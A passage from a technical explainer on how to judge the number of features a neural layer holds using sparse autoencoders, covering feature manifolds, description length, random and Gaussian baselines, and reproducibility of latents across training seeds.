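Many latents can also cover a single feature that isn't a straight line. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* cites evidence that language models arrange some concepts related to time in circles. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle in a plane. As the dictionary grew, the latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. If 24 latents cover the circle evenly, they have equal shares and $F$ is 24, or 12 per neuron, even though the layer represents only one angle and its PR is 2.

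An SAE that spends its latents this way may have too few left for rare features. Michaud and colleagues model training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. Feature $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it $k$ latents reduces its loss to $k^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found is proportional to $K$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, it grows only as

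$$K^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only 5.6 times as many features.

They also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was curved. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, so counting its latents would overstate the number found by more than 30 times. They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the trained SAEs didn't divide the curve into ever smaller pieces, and their loss soon stopped falling.

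### Choosing the dictionary size by description length

One less arbitrary way to choose $K$ is to pick the dictionary that compresses the activations best. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* credits Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) with connecting SAEs to this principle, known as minimum description length. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the activations to a chosen accuracy. It includes the bits that identify the active latents and give their values, plus the bits for sending the dictionary once, which add little per input if there are many inputs.

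If $L$ latents are active on each input and each value takes $B$ bits, a simple code needs about

$$L\,(B+\log_2 K)$$

bits per input. With 32 active latents out of 32,768 and 7 bits per value, this is $32\times(7+15)=704$ bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the name of each latent. It therefore shortens the description only if fewer than 30.6 latents are then needed on average for the same accuracy.

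This criterion can reject latents that a sparsity penalty would favour. Suppose two on-off features are each active on 10% of inputs, independently, and each has its own latent. Adding a third latent for inputs where both features are active lowers the average number of active latents from 0.20 to 0.19. But if each latent is coded separately, the number of bits needed to state which latents are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954 per input. The third latent is worthwhile if the features occur together often enough to reduce the number of bits. For example, if they are active together on 5% of inputs, the number falls from 0.938 to 0.859.

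The best dictionary size still depends on the accuracy required. Suppose each point on a circle of radius 1 must be reconstructed from a single latent with value 1. Six latents are enough for a mean squared error below 0.1, but an error below 0.001 takes 58. Gaussian data also have a shortest description, even though they contain no separate features to recover. Minimizing description length can therefore discourage wasteful splitting, but a best size above the width doesn't establish superposition.

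### Random directions and untrained networks

A stronger check is whether the same count appears when the dictionary's directions are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with dictionaries 32 times the layer's width on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In some SAEs, they froze either the encoder or the dictionary directions at random values. In others, they let the dictionary directions change only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

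The random baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe the latents. On probing, which tests whether latents identify named concepts, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On editing facts by changing latents, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

The SAE with frozen dictionary directions also had almost as many live latents as the fully trained one, with 0.5% of latents dead compared with 0.1%. Both SAEs therefore had nearly 32 live latents per dimension, although the first had learned no directions.

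Learned directions did matter on other tests. In one comparison, a trained SAE accounted for 85% of the variance in the activations, while one with frozen directions accounted for only 58%. Shi and colleagues also cite a more demanding editing test, based on a known circuit in GPT-2, on which frozen directions did much worse than trained ones. They point out that the frozen SAEs still learn their thresholds and any weights that aren't frozen. The baselines therefore show that a high score or a high live-latent count is limited evidence about the dictionary's directions, but they don't show that all SAE latents are meaningless.

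Another baseline replaces the network instead of the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomised weights. In many settings, particularly in larger models, descriptions of the latents were about as accurate as those for trained networks. Latents from randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

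A dictionary count above the width may reflect real superposition even in an untrained network. One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text already has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. A layer could then hold many recoverable token features in superposition without having learned any of them. Comparison with an untrained network therefore helps separate learned structure from structure inherited from the text, but it doesn't show whether the layer is in superposition.

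### Gaussian data with the same covariance

To test for structure that PR cannot detect, a researcher can compare SAEs trained on the real activations with SAEs trained on Gaussian data that have the same covariance matrix. The two datasets have the same eigenvalues, PR and effective rank, so any difference between the SAEs beyond chance variation must come from something the covariance omits, such as sparsity. Gaussian data with a given covariance could come from any number of Gaussian features, so they contain no evidence of a particular number above the rank.

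Other controls preserve different properties:

| Control | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary directions | The layer's activations | Learned directions in the SAE |
| Randomised network | The inputs and the architecture | What the network learned |
| Each neuron shuffled separately | Each neuron's distribution of values | Correlations and other relations between neurons |
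| Gaussian data with matched covariance | Every variance and correlation | Sparsity and all other non-Gaussian structure |

*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) compares a transformer trained on particle-physics data with two controls, shuffling and an untrained network. Standard measures of SAE quality did not distinguish the trained network from either control. Shuffling makes the neurons uncorrelated, so it usually changes PR. The Gaussian token inputs that Heap and colleagues used as a further control don't preserve the covariance of the layer's activations either. SAEs often reconstructed that control much less well, but some of the difference could come from a different covariance spectrum.

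Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did match the covariance. Li used the same method to train SAEs on real activations from DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors, and on Gaussian substitutes. The table shows the results for layer 11 of each network, with each SAE tested on the kind of data it was trained on.

| Network and dictionary size | Data | Variance not accounted for | Latents active per vector |
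|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, 6,144 | Real | 9.6% | 223 |
| SigLIP, 6,144 | Gaussian | 10.6% | 819 |
| DINOv2, 3,072 | Real | 4.5% | 76 |
| DINOv2, 3,072 | Gaussian | 7.4% | 376 |

The SAEs used about a quarter as many active latents for the real activations in SigLIP and a fifth as many in DINOv2, and still reconstructed them more accurately. Since the covariances matched, PR could not have revealed this difference. The layers therefore have non-Gaussian structure that the SAEs can use.

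The number of latents in use would have been a poor way to detect that structure. If Gaussian data are isotropic and the latents point evenly in all directions, every latent has the same share of the activation and $F$ equals its maximum, $K$. So $F$ can be larger for data without features than for data with them. The useful comparison is how many latents each input needs for a given accuracy.

An SAE can do better on a layer's activations than on the Gaussian control even if the layer has no more features than dimensions. A layer with one sparse feature per neuron is non-Gaussian, and an SAE would need fewer active latents for it than for a Gaussian substitute. A stricter control would have the same covariance and exactly $m$ independent sparse features. The earlier construction $W = C^{1/2}Q$ produces such a control if $Q$ is a square rotation matrix. Researchers could use it to check whether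 one sparse feature per dimension is enough to explain the SAE's results.

### Latents that recur in another SAE

Latents that depend on the random start of an SAE's training are poor candidates for features of the network. Li trained five SAEs on each layer from different random starts and matched 128 latents from each with their closest counterparts in the others. Li then removed one latent's contribution from the layer, measured the change in the network's output, and did the same for its match. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

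In layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 latents and 70% passed with 3,072. If the sampled latents are typical of their dictionaries, about 2,490 latents in the larger dictionary and 2,150 in the smaller one would have a match in another SAE. Doubling the dictionary raised the estimated number of reproducible latents by only 16%. Counting reproducible latents may be better than counting all of them, but Li developed the test on the larger dictionary, and two sizes are too few to show a plateau.

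Both estimates exceed twice the layer's 768 dimensions, so separate latents for positive and negative values cannot fully explain them. The estimates could still include pieces of split or curved features, if different SAEs divide those features in similar ways. The controls make chance matches an unlikely explanation. When the second SAE had random directions, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. When it was trained on Gaussian data, at most one of 2,560 passed. The Gaussian control compared real SAEs with Gaussian ones, so it doesn't show how often two Gaussian SAEs would match each other.

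In layer 6 of DINOv2, only 12% of pairs passed. An SAE for that layer used an average of 552 latents per vector, many more than in layer 11. Most latents in that dictionary had no reliable counterpart in another SAE, so the dictionary's size is weak evidence of how many features the layer has.

### When the count is too low

$F$ can also miss superposition. Suppose a layer of 512 neurons represents 1,000 recoverable features, each with its own latent, and their shares of the activation are proportional to $1/i$. The shares are $p_i = 1/(7.485\,i)$, since $1/i$ adds up to 7.485 over the first 1,000 features. Their entropy is 5.19, so

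$$F = e^{5.19} \approx 180.$$

This gives about 0.35 effective features per neuron, although the layer holds almost two. When features are used this way, $F$ doesn't exceed 512 until there are about 5,400 of them, more than ten per neuron.

The low value doesn't mean that 180 neurons could store the features without interference, because making a feature rare lowers $F$ but the feature still needs its own direction, as with the four unequal features in the previous section. Two independent features with 90% and 10% of the activation have an $F$ of only 1.38. Making the second one rarer brings $F$ closer to 1, but the layer still needs two dimensions.

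$F$ can also be higher than the number of neurons needed. If two equally used non-negative features are never active together, $F$ is 2, but one neuron can store them as $h = f_1 - f_2$ and a ReLU decoder can recover both exactly. $F$ is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the number of neurons needed, which also depends on which features occur together and on the decoder.

A count is also too low if the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and SAEs with only 4,096 latents. Even if an SAE used every latent equally, $F$ could be at most a quarter of the true number.

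A dictionary of the right size can also miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more frequent than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. If every latent had been in use, the number of live latents would have matched the number of features, even though most latents didn't match a feature. A correct count therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found the features.

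### Comparing networks instead of counting features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* recommends using $F$ for comparisons, not as a literal number of features, because different dictionary sizes and penalties can give different counts for the same network. It argues that comparisons remain meaningful if the SAE settings are the same. It makes a partial exception for the reversal and sorting models, suggesting that the absolute value of $F$ may be meaningful there because it followed the width so closely.

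Used this way, $F$ shows how networks change during and after training. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced $F$ by up to 50% in the networks that learned the odd-or-even tasks. The researchers suggest that each feature then needs several neurons as backup, which leaves room for fewer features. In a network learning modular addition, $F$ fell sharply when the network went from memorising its training examples to solving new ones.

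They also tested the idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. If it does, training a network to resist such examples should reduce superposition. $F$ fell by up to 60% in networks that had to distinguish ten classes, but it as much as doubled in networks that had to distinguish two classes. Wide networks tended to gain effective features, while narrow ones tended to lose them.

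These comparisons could still mislead even with the same SAE settings, because adversarial training could change how finely an SAE splits features, or how evenly it uses its latents, without changing the number of features in the network. By the splitting formula, $F$ would double if every latent split in two, matching the largest increase in the two-class networks. Checking whether the additional latents recur in other SAEs, and whether $F$ rises by the same factor with a larger dictionary, would help distinguish new features from finer splitting.
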